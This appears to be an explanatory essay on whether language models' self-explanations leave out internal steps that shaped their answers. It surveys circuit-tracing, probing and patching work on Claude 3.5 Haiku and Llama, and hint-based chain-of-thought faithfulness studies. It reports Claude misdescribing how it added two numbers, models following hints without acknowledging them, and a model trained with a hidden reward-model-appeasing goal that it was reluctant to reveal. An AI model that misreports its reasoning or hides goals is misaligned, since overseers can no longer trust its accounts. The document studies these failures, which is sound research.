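# Whether AI self-reports omit intermediate quantities that shaped the output

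## What is an intermediate quantity, and when has a report left it out?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It produces an answer to a question this way, and if asked how it reached the answer, it produces an explanation the same way. Much of what the network computes between the question and the answer does not appear in its text. An explanation may mention some of this computation, omit it, or describe steps that never happened. For a long time researchers could study only the text, but they can now examine and alter part of a network's internal state and compare what they find with what the model writes about itself.

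Such a network's methods come from training, not direct programming. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until it produces the right continuations, and its developers do not know what procedures have resulted until somebody investigates.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which processes the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Each run from input to scores is called a forward pass, so a twenty-token answer takes about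 twenty forward passes.

The list of numbers that represents the network's state at one layer and one position is an activation. Layers do not overwrite activations. They add to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the state after layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

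Here $h_0$ is the list that represents the input token, and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the contributions of the two parts of layer $k$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. They can experiment on it by altering one contribution and letting the rest of the pass continue as usual. Information can also stay in the sum long after the last layer that uses it.

A self-report is text in which a model describes how it reached an answer. One kind is a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Its tokens are fed back in as input, so they can affect the answer. The other kind is a post hoc explanation, which the model writes on request after it has answered, too late to affect the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) stresses that a further forward pass produces this explanation with the answer already in place,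 and that nothing guarantees that this pass draws on the representation behind the decision. The model could be composing a plausible story from the answer alone. Agreement between a self-report and the process that produced the output is usually called faithfulness.

To say that a self-report has left something out, one first needs a definition of the something. Call the input $x$, the output $y$, and a thing the system computes between them $m$. Then $m$ is an intermediate quantity if changing $m$, with $x$ held fixed, changes $y$. The definition is causal, so it is not enough that $m$ sits somewhere in the network. Barez and colleagues give the measurement in a form that fits it:

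$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M\left(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}]})\right)$$

In this formula, $f$ is the model, $S$ is the part of it that carries $m$, $\tilde{h}$ is the value the experimenter substitutes there, and $M$ is a number computed from the output, such as the gap in score between "Austin" and a rival word. If $M$ differs between the two runs, $m$ mattered for this input, by this measure. Such a deliberate change is called an intervention. The choice of $M$ matters because an edit can lower a word's probability without changing which word ranks first. The choice of $\tilde{h}$ also matters, and it can be zero, an average, or a value from another run.

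### Texas, between Dallas and Austin

In the best-known worked case, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked whether the model first works out the state or has memorized the ending from similar sentences in its training data.

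Reading this off individual neurons is hard, because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore built a stand-in for the model, in which 30 million artificial units called features replace the MLPs. Few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to something a person can name. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it. They then build an attribution graph, a diagram whose arrows show which active features drive which others on one prompt. The companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), defines the strength of an arrow as the activation of the source feature times the weight of its connection to the target. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it, typically keeping a tenth of its nodes and losing about a fifth of the behavior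 it explains.

On the Dallas prompt, the pruned graph contained a two-step route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which then combined with features that the word "capital" had activated to favor "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside this route.

The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those that favor the names of capital cities in general. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that favor capital names but barely affected the Texas features. The model named other states' capitals when the Dallas features were suppressed, and it completed the sentence with something other than a capital when the features that favor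 capital names were suppressed.

The researchers then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. Returning to the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, concludes that the model uses the intermediate step to determine its answer. This follows the definition above, since the input still contained Dallas, only the model's internal representation of the state had changed, and the output changed to the new state's capital.

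The California features alone probably don't explain why the model answers "Sacramento", since California has more famous cities and the suppression experiments had already shown that the output depends separately on the features for "capital". The swap also worked with places that are not U.S. states, although the researchers sometimes had to inject the new features more strongly. They suspect that these features fit less naturally into the model's mechanism.

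A second group has since found the same step in another model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces the Dallas prompt through Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own neurons rather than a stand-in. Automatic tracing picked out 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups matching those of Lindsey and colleagues. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named state capitals, but of other states. So the step does not look like an artifact of one model or of the feature method.

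It is unclear how far this result generalizes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that the cases they present are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so the graphs show what information flows between positions but not why the model moved it, as Ameisen and colleagues explain. Texas is a well-supported intermediate quantity on this prompt, but certainly not the only one.

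### Three accounts of "Austin"

If someone asked the model how it arrived at "Austin", it might give one of three hypothetical replies. The first, "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin," names the intermediate quantity, Texas. The second, "Austin is the capital of the state that contains Dallas," is true but omits Texas. The third claims that the model went through the state capitals in alphabetical order until it came to one near Dallas. Nothing in the circuit analysis corresponds to such a search.

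The reply without Texas is an omission because it fails to state a quantity that helped cause the output. The alphabetical story also omits Texas, but it is a misdescription as well, because it states a process that the system did not use. Anthropic found a real case of misdescription when Claude explained a sum by the schoolbook method of carrying the one, although it had computed the sum by other methods.

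A forward pass produces a long list of numbers at every layer and every position. No sentence could state them all, so every self-report omits nearly all of them. Criticizing a report for an omission is therefore only meaningful if the critic names a particular quantity and gives some reason why a listener would want to know about it.

The shortcut makes the line between an incomplete account and a false one less clear than the invented replies suggest. If the model wrote that it just remembered Austin as the answer that goes with Dallas, it would be describing something that plausibly did contribute, but omitting the step through Texas. Whether that account is false or only incomplete depends on whether "just" is taken to mean that nothing else contributed.

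The reply that names Texas is correct, but that does not show that the model drew it from the computation behind the answer. Any model with ordinary knowledge of American geography could write that sentence, even one that had memorized "Austin" as the answer and never represented Texas. To find out where the explanation came from, an experimenter would have to alter the model's internal state and see whether the explanation changed too.

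Deliberate concealment is a much stronger claim than omission, though the two can produce identical text. A model conceals a quantity only if the quantity is available to the computation that writes the report and some goal or learned disposition keeps it out. Anthropic describes an experiment that comes close to this, using a version of Claude whose training had given it a hidden goal of appeasing the biases of reward models, which are auxiliary models that score outputs during training. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked directly, but features inside it represented appeasing those biases. The researchers had the unusual advantage of knowing what the model was hiding. Nobody has that knowledge about an ordinary model, and a report that leaves out Texas gives no grounds for suspecting a motive.

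### Unmentioned, or out of reach

When a report omits something, the omission alone doesn't show whether the model could have reported it, but sometimes the rest of the model's text does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies models that write a long stretch of thinking text before a separate answer. The experimenters placed a hint pointing to a particular answer in the prompt and kept the cases in which it had influenced the model. They then searched the thinking text and the answer for words that acknowledged the hint. They found such words in the thinking text in 87.8 percent of cases and in the answer in 32.8 percent. In many cases, only the thinking text mentioned the hint. Lack of access cannot explain those omissions, because the acknowledgment was already in the model's context when it wrote the answer. The answer alone mentioned the hint in 0.5 percent of cases, compared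 with the roughly 4 percent expected if the two mentions were independent.

Cases with no acknowledgment anywhere are harder to interpret. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes the influence in these cases as below the level of verbalization, but a keyword search can't establish that. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought may also reflect a hint without stating it.

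Eftekharizadeh explains why more text of the same kind would not help. If an explanation never mentions something that the experimenter knows changed the answer, the computation that produced the explanation may have had no contact with that cause, or the cause may have shaped the explanation's wording or emphasis without being named. The transcript would be the same in both cases. Eftekharizadeh therefore defines access by intervention, much as the definition of an intermediate quantity does. The explanation has causal access to a quantity if replacing that quantity's representation with an alternative moves the explanation toward what it would have been under the alternative, and moves it further than a matched edit without that content does.

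### Present, attributed, perturbable, used

The last clause, about the matched edit, is included because a quantity can look important inside a network in several ways without the network using it. In a study of how models explain answers that a hint has changed, Eftekharizadeh summarizes the distinction as present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used. These terms apply to Texas as follows.

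| Finding | What an experimenter would observe | How it could happen without the model using Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The name of the state is recoverable from an activation | No later layer takes the information up |
| Attributed | Components that carry Texas get much of the credit for "Austin" | Those components matter for fluent text of any kind |
| Perturbable | Disturbing those components changes the answer | Any disturbance of that size, at that place, would change it |
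| Causally used | Putting California in place of Texas yields "Sacramento" | A matched edit carrying no state at all would have to do as well |

The standard tool for showing presence is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from activations. The simplest probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the researchers fit to labeled examples, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that researchers train the probe after the model's own training is over, so a good probe shows that the activations correlate with the property but does not show whether the model uses the property in its predictions.

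Even a successful probe doesn't prove that a property is present in the model, because a sufficiently flexible probe can compute the property itself or fit noise. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. Researchers call the difference selectivity. A simple probe may also fail because the information is there in a form it cannot detect.

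Attribution methods distribute credit for an output among the parts of a network. The arrows in the Dallas graph are one example. Another, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of replacing what one component passes to another without carrying out the replacement. It multiplies the difference between the signals in two runs by the sensitivity of the output to that signal:

$$s \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h} \cdot \left(h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{corrupt}}\right)$$

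The "clean" run has the original input and the "corrupt" run has an altered one. Barez and colleagues note that the method is attractive because it scores every connection in a network with two forward passes and one backward pass, but that its straight-line approximation can miss effects that depend on several components at once. In the Llama study, tracing also picked out a group of neurons for the general notion of a state, and this was the only one of the six groups whose manipulation did not change the model's top answer. The neurons may still have shifted the probabilities, so the result is only weak evidence that the model did not use them, but it is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof that a component affected the answer.

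Ablation and patching do change the model's activations. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. Patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input. Roughly, ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behavior, while patching in an activation from an input that produces the behavior tests whether its content is enough to cause the behavior on an input that otherwise wouldn't. Amnesic probing combines ablation with probing. Researchers find the direction $w$ along which a probe detects a property, subtract the part of the activation that lies along $w$, and observe how the output changes.

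$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

The subtraction has to remove all of the property and nothing else, a requirement that *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) attributes to recent work on such interventions. In practice, it may fail on both counts. Even if the output stays the same, the property may still have shaped it, because Barez and colleagues expect redundant copies and alternative pathways to be common. With the Dallas prompt, for example, the shortcut means that one route might make up for the loss of another.

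If the output does change, one has to ask what about the edit changed it. A foreign activation is a shock to the network whatever it represents. Eftekharizadeh's remedy is to repeat the intervention with a control that is as similar as possible in size, place and construction but lacks the content under test, and to count only the excess:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

where $\Delta$ is the movement of the output, $I_C$ is the intervention on the quantity and $I_0$ is the control. For a patch, the natural control is an activation from a run with different content. If both move the output equally far in the same direction, the content did no work. The California swap is persuasive for the same reason. A mere shock to the network might have dislodged "Austin", but it had little chance of landing on Sacramento. Some doubt remains even then, since an intervention can act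 through a parallel pathway that normally lies dormant, a problem that Eftekharizadeh credits to earlier work by Makelov and colleagues.

A small vision experiment shows that information can be present in a network yet have no effect on its output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, between one and ten per image, until it made no mistakes on their test images. Such a network cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the others, and the prediction depends on its final state.

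Huang and Chang trained probes to recover the total count from single tokens. In the final layers, the probes could read the count for the whole image from a token that covered one object, with more than 90 percent accuracy. They then patched those tokens, inserting the activation of an object from a two-object image into the run on a one-object image. When they did this in the final layers, the network still answered "one". The count was easy to read from the object's token but did not affect the answer. Huang and Chang suggest, tentatively, that attention had by then stopped carrying information from the object tokens to CLS.

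This is a toy network with a toy task, though the pattern held across 20 pairs of images. Suppose a network like this could describe its own working, and its description left out the count in those late object tokens. If a probe then found the count, the network would seem to have been hiding something, even though the omitted count had no effect on the answer.

The middle layers reversed the pattern. Probes recovered the count poorly from object tokens in these layers, but patching those tokens flipped the answer from one to two, or from two to one, even though the object itself looked the same in both images. With three or four objects, patching moved the answer toward the other image's count but often stopped short of it, which suggests that the tokens carried a rough precursor of the total. A researcher who relied on probes would have found little evidence of such a quantity and had no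 reason to expect a report to mention it.

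## Does a model name the steps that circuit analysis finds?

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained a few of the answers that Lindsey and colleagues traced, so its explanations can be compared with the traces. For an addition problem, it described a method that did not appear in the trace, but for a medical question it named the intermediate quantity that the researchers had found.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave the model the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced its answer, 95, back through the features active on the equals sign. They also recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some features responded to one particular number, some to any number with a certain last digit, and others to any number of roughly a certain size.

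From there the computation split into parallel pathways. The least precise pathway estimated the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 activated a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activated a feature for sums near 92. Another pathway computed the last digit. Features for a final 6 and a final 9 activated a feature for that combination, which activated a feature for sums ending in 5. A third pathway, of intermediate precision, helped narrow down the size. Together the pathways activated a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model answered 95.

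The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorized addition table. The model needs such entries because of how a single feature works. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is positive. If one input depends on the first number, $a$, and another on the second, $b$, the total has the form $p(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$, and therefore

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

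A feature that detects sums of 5 has to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore can't get from two numbers to "the sum is 5" in one step, and it uses features for particular pairs as an intermediate step.

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the whole last-digit pathway weakened, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they suppressed the rough-size features instead, the size estimate weakened and the last-digit pathway worked as before.

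Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the sum in a conversation and told it to answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the conversational setting had not made it switch to the schoolbook method.

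The reply is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the reply omits the estimate near 92, which largely determined the tens digit, and instead describes a carry that does not appear in the graph.

The researchers suggest that the model learned to do sums and to explain them in different ways. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations that people had written, but it learned to do them through training that adjusted its internal numbers until the right answers came out, which didn't require the method in those explanations. Anthropic says the mismatch "may reflect" this difference, and the experiment does not test it directly. A commenter on a copy of Anthropic's post on the forum LessWrong took the exchange as a sign of poor introspection more than of deception. That seems the better reading, because nothing in the experiment suggests that the model had a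 goal that would lead it to leave the estimate out of its reply.

The instruction to answer in one word made the model produce the sum without writing any working. Models that do write their working often carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) split written solutions to 101 additions of four- and six-digit numbers into 5,598 short pieces. In 195 of them the model explicitly added a carry from an earlier column, and in another 405 it recorded an output digit, often with a new carry. Once written, a carry is part of the model's input for the next column. Claude's explanation may therefore roughly describe what a model does when it can write out its working, though not what this model did when it had to answer at once.

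### A diagnosis behind a question

In the medical case, the prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The question was which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model answered visual disturbances, and its other likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure.

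The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but Lindsey and colleagues found features for it that were active before the model answered. Some of these features respond most strongly to the word itself. The pregnancy contributed most to activating the preeclampsia features, followed by the blood pressure and then the other symptoms. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, were also active, but more weakly. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. Preeclampsia was therefore an intermediate quantity in this answer by the causal definition, as Texas was in the Dallas experiment.

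After its answer, the model wrote in a rationale that the presentation "strongly suggests preeclampsia" and that visual disturbances are a warning sign. So this time it did name the intermediate quantity, which was its leading diagnosis. It didn't mention the rival diagnosis or how close that was, although the suppression experiment shows that the model would have chosen it instead. It also didn't mention that the pregnancy had counted for more than the liver enzymes.

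The paper gives three more medical examples, and the first two follow a similar pattern. For a sudden severe headache, the model suggested asking about neck stiffness, and both its features and its text referred to subarachnoid hemorrhage, a kind of stroke. For a student with fever, headache and a stiff neck, it suggested asking about a rash, and both its features and its text referred to meningitis.

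In the last example, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. It wrote that the answer would greatly change the diagnostic approach and that chest pain could point to something life-threatening. The graph contained features for both diagnoses the model named, heart failure and acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart). But Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had weighed how well chest pain separates the two conditions, or whether the danger had influenced the choice at all, so the model's stated reasons for the question remain unconfirmed.

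### The planned rhyme

In the paper's best-known result, the model wrote the second line of a couplet, rhyming "rabbit" with "grab it". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise until it reached the last word.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a line ending in "habit". Injecting features for "green" made it write a line ending in "green", which made sense but did not rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", 70 percent of the time. The planned word also shaped what came before it. In the original line, the "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which set up a comparison with a starving rabbit. The interventions worked only at the line break, which is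 good evidence that the model chose the word there.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether the model improvised the rest or made plans that their features failed to capture.

The experimenters do not report asking the model how it chose its rhyme, so the case shows that the model planned but not that it failed to report the plan. The poem ends with "rabbit" but does not reveal that the model had settled on that word first, or that "habit" had been a candidate. Asking would be easy and informative, because any poet could say "I picked the rhyme first and wrote towards it." As in the Texas example, though, the experimenters would also have to change the planned word to learn whether the reply drew on it.

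### Might the model have carried after all?

The claim that the model misdescribed its method assumes that it did not carry a digit. The evidence for that assumption is weaker than the evidence that the model used the two pathways, because an intervention can show that a pathway matters, but showing that no other process contributed requires more evidence.

The suppression result of 98 is consistent with the model carrying a 1. Replacing the 6 with a 9 gives 9 + 9 = 18, which still carries a 1, so the schoolbook method would also have given 98. The result also suggests that the estimate near 92 did not determine the tens digit by itself, since 88 is closer to 92 than 98 is. Ameisen and colleagues say that other signals of size preserved the 9. A better test would remove the carry by changing the 9 in 59 to a 0 in the last-digit pathway only. A model that carried would then answer 86, while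 one that took its tens digit from the size of the original sum would answer 96.

The graphs cannot settle the question either, because they describe the stand-in rather than the model itself. The largest stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku still had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. The researchers add the missing part back as error nodes, which influence the rest of the graph but cannot be interpreted, and which could in principle include a carry. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in a stand-in and in the model it imitated, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. Their interventions are also coarse. The researchers usually alter several features at once, and they try a range of layers and use the one where the effect is largest. One result did not fit the simple explanation, because suppressing the final 9 gave 91,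 whereas adding 6 to itself would have given 92.

For other prompts, the graphs miss the main step. Asked in a multiple-choice question when World War II ended, the model picked option B, 1945. The graph showed little more than that the model answered "B" because a feature marking the correct answer was active after "(B)". It did not show how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention, which the method holds fixed. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their published cases from the minority of prompts on which the method worked, so readers cannot use these cases to estimate how often explanations match circuits.

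*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a direct search for a carry, though in a Llama model. The experimenters paired sums that needed a carry with sums that did not, and looked for a part of the activation that would add or remove the carry when they swapped it between the two. The candidate they found in the middle layers probably represented the tens digit of the answer, which always changed along with the carry in those pairs. When they chose pairs at random, which broke the link, the search failed completely. This supports the view that such models add without carrying, but the experiment tested only one kind of representation, and in another model.

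### Arithmetic in other models

Several groups have since examined how open models add, and parallel partial results keep turning up. What the parts are is less settled.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in two Llama 3 models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2. In their main example, the model computes 347 + 231 = 578. When they replaced the activity of its units neurons with the activity from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer became 573. In the smaller Llama model, such swaps produced the intended hybrid answer in 51 percent of cases for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. Handling the digits separately is closer to column addition than Claude's rough estimate is. If such a model said that it had added each column separately, it would be largely right, at least for the sums tested,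 which the researchers chose so that no column needed a carry.

Other work describes the partial results as positions on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), argue that models represent numbers by periodic features and add them much as one adds angles. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such a mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, with 28 neurons in layer 18 at its core. Each circle keeps track of a remainder. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of this work, gives the example of 6 + 8:

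$$
\begin{aligned}
6 + 8 &\equiv 0 \pmod 2\\
6 + 8 &\equiv 4 \pmod 5\\
6 + 8 &\equiv 4 \pmod{10}
\end{aligned}
$$

No single circle identifies the answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that 14 looks the same as 4, 9 and 19 on the circle for remainders after division by 5, so the model needs a larger circle to tell them apart. A phrase like "addition circuit" suggests a single mechanism, but researchers find several that only work together.

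The circles and Claude's pathways may be two descriptions of the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the periodic method, though some features, such as those for answers that start with certain digits, do not fit it. They also find much in common with Nikankin and colleagues' earlier account of arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". This overlap makes it harder to say what a correct self-report would be. For the same computation, a model might be right to say either that it compared remainders or that it combined a few rules of thumb.

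Not all models use this mechanism, however. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026) studied a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic. The last digits of the two numbers were easy to read from its activations, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that, in models that learn addition from scratch, whether periodic features appear depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens.

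Some networks do represent carries. *Dynamic Latent Routing* (2026) reports that Quirke and colleagues identified an internal state with three values for each column. The state represents whether the column's digits add up to less than 9 (no carry is possible), more than 9 (a carry is certain), or exactly 9 (a carry depends on the columns to the right). "I carried the one" could be an accurate report from a network like this, but a network that doesn't represent carries could produce the same sentence.

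### Why preeclampsia and not the estimate?

One possible answer is that preeclampsia is a single word in the model's vocabulary, and some of the model's features for the condition respond to that word. Many arithmetic features are much harder to put into words, even for specialists. Ameisen and colleagues report that, based on ordinary text examples, they had thought a feature for adding 6 and 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5. They saw the difference only when they looked at the grid of 10,000 sums.

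This cannot be the whole explanation, because the steps in the addition case can be described in ordinary words the model knows. People who estimate in their heads say things like "It's about 92 and it ends in 5, so 95."

It seems to matter more whether people usually mention such a quantity when they explain that kind of answer. Doctors justify a question by naming the diagnosis they suspect, and people who explain a written sum mention the carry. A model that had only learned to imitate these explanations would name preeclampsia and would also claim to have carried the one, whatever it had computed. The usual explanation matches the circuit in the medical case but not in the addition case. So the researchers' account of why Claude misdescribes its addition can also explain why it correctly reports the diagnosis, even if it has no access to its own computation in either case. The published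 evidence neither shows nor rules out that this happened.

The wording of the question may have contributed. "How did you get that?" can be a request for the history of an answer, but a teacher who asks it often wants to see that the pupil can justify the result. Claude's reply works as a justification, since anyone who follows the steps will get 95, but it is wrong as a history. A reader would naturally take it as a history because Claude wrote in the past tense that it "carried the 1". The medical rationale is also a justification, since it is about the patient rather than what went on inside the model. It would be a fairer test of whether Claude could report the estimate to ask explicitly for the process and tell Claude that an unusual method was fine. Lindsey and colleagues publish only the one exchange.

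Another difference is that carrying is a sequence of steps, while Claude's pathways run in parallel. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests that models may turn parallel computation into a sequential story, as people may also do, though it calls that comparison speculative. The medical rationale fits this suggestion because it follows a single line from symptoms to diagnosis to question and omits the rival diagnosis that was active at the same time.

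Two cases are too few to distinguish these possibilities, and the method is also biased, because researchers build their diagrams from features they can label. A quantity that nobody has a word for is likely to end up in an unlabeled node or an error node, so it rarely becomes an example that one could ask a model about.

Sums that arise outside arithmetic problems would make better tests, because the quantity has a plain name but people might not think to mention it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude's feature for adding 6 and 9 also helps predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998. Someone who asked where the year came from would probably expect the model to say it remembered the article.

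Similarly, when asked which month comes six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then turns 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving part of the activation from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt. In more than 60 percent of trials, the model then gave the sum implied by the month question, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never gave a month. The researchers could also make the model name a different month by changing the internal sum, but they had to amplify the signal tenfold, so Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that further training on month questions sharpened the same base-10 features, so such training does not seem to replace the method.

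Llama often gets month questions with large offsets wrong, such as the month twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues moved the activations from wrongly answered questions into addition prompts, the model gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 percent of trials. In those trials, the model had added correctly but made its mistake when converting the sum to a month. If the model's explanation included the missing sum, a user could see where the error was.

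## How often do models fail to mention a hint that changed their answer?

Circuit analysis explains one case at a time, and only on prompts where the method succeeds. To measure how often models leave out a cause, researchers add a possible cause of the answer to the prompt, check whether the answer changes, and then check whether the model's account mentions that cause. This test doesn't require looking inside the network, so it works on any model that shows its reasoning, and it can produce thousands of cases.

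### What the test counts

The experimenter puts a multiple-choice question to a model and records the answer. The experimenter then asks again with a hint added, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model chose something else the first time and now chooses C, the case counts as influenced. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the chain of thought from each influenced case and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, writes the resulting rate as

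$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{|\text{influenced} \cap \text{acknowledged}|}{|\text{influenced}|}$$

Young gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, 498 questions five times each, with a different written hint toward a wrong answer each time, for a total of 2,490 runs. The model switched to the hinted option in 1,193 runs, and the acknowledgment rate is calculated from only these. The judge found an acknowledgment in 74.8 percent of them, or about 892. In the other 301 or so, the hint had apparently changed the answer, but the chain of thought contained no acknowledgment of it.

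The other 1,297 runs do not count because they provide no evidence that the hint decided the answer. In these runs, the model mostly kept its original answer, had already chosen the hinted option without the hint, or switched to a third option.

This choice of denominator makes the rate easy to misread. MiniMax-M2.5, another model in the study, has a rate of 73.1 percent, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's. But hints changed its answer only 554 times, so it followed a hint without acknowledging it about 149 times, half as often as DeepSeek-R1. Readers also need the influence rate to know how often a user would meet such an answer.

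Chance is another complication, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose that adding a hint moves 30 percent of a model's answers to the hinted option, and that another 10 percent move to an option that was neither the first answer nor the hint. The hint presumably did not cause those other moves. With four options, they are spread over two, so one would expect about 5 percent of answers to reach the hinted option by chance as well. In general, if $p$ is the share that moves to the hinted option, $q$ the share that moves to other options and $n$ the number of options, the fraction of influenced cases that the hint really caused is about

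$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}$$

In this example $\alpha$ is 0.83, so about one in six of the cases counted as influenced had nothing to do with the hint, and a model should not be penalized for failing to mention the hint in those cases. Some researchers correct for this by dividing the raw rate by $\alpha$. Young reduces the problem by always taking the model's top-scoring token, though answers from models that run on remote servers can still vary.

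Repeating each question many times is more thorough. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) samples two small models 500 times on each question without a hint and 500 times with each of several hints, such as a suggestion attributed to a professor or a friend. This gives a good estimate of how much a hint raises an option's frequency, but it can't show which individual answers the hint changed. If a hint raised an option's frequency from 20 to 60 percent, about a third of the answers that matched the hint would have occurred anyway.

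### The early results

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and asked for a chain of thought. Some prompts contained worked examples whose correct answer was always A, and in others the user suggested an answer. These additions lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

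These models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked them to. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, and a longer account might leave out less. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, some of them fairly innocent, such as a professor's opinion or a tag that looked like metadata and contained the answer. Others suggested misconduct, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system and that the correct answer was A.

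According to Anthropic's summary of the work, Claude mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. For the more worrying hints, Claude did so in 41 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 19 percent. The chains of thought that left the hint out were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Omissions were more common on harder questions.

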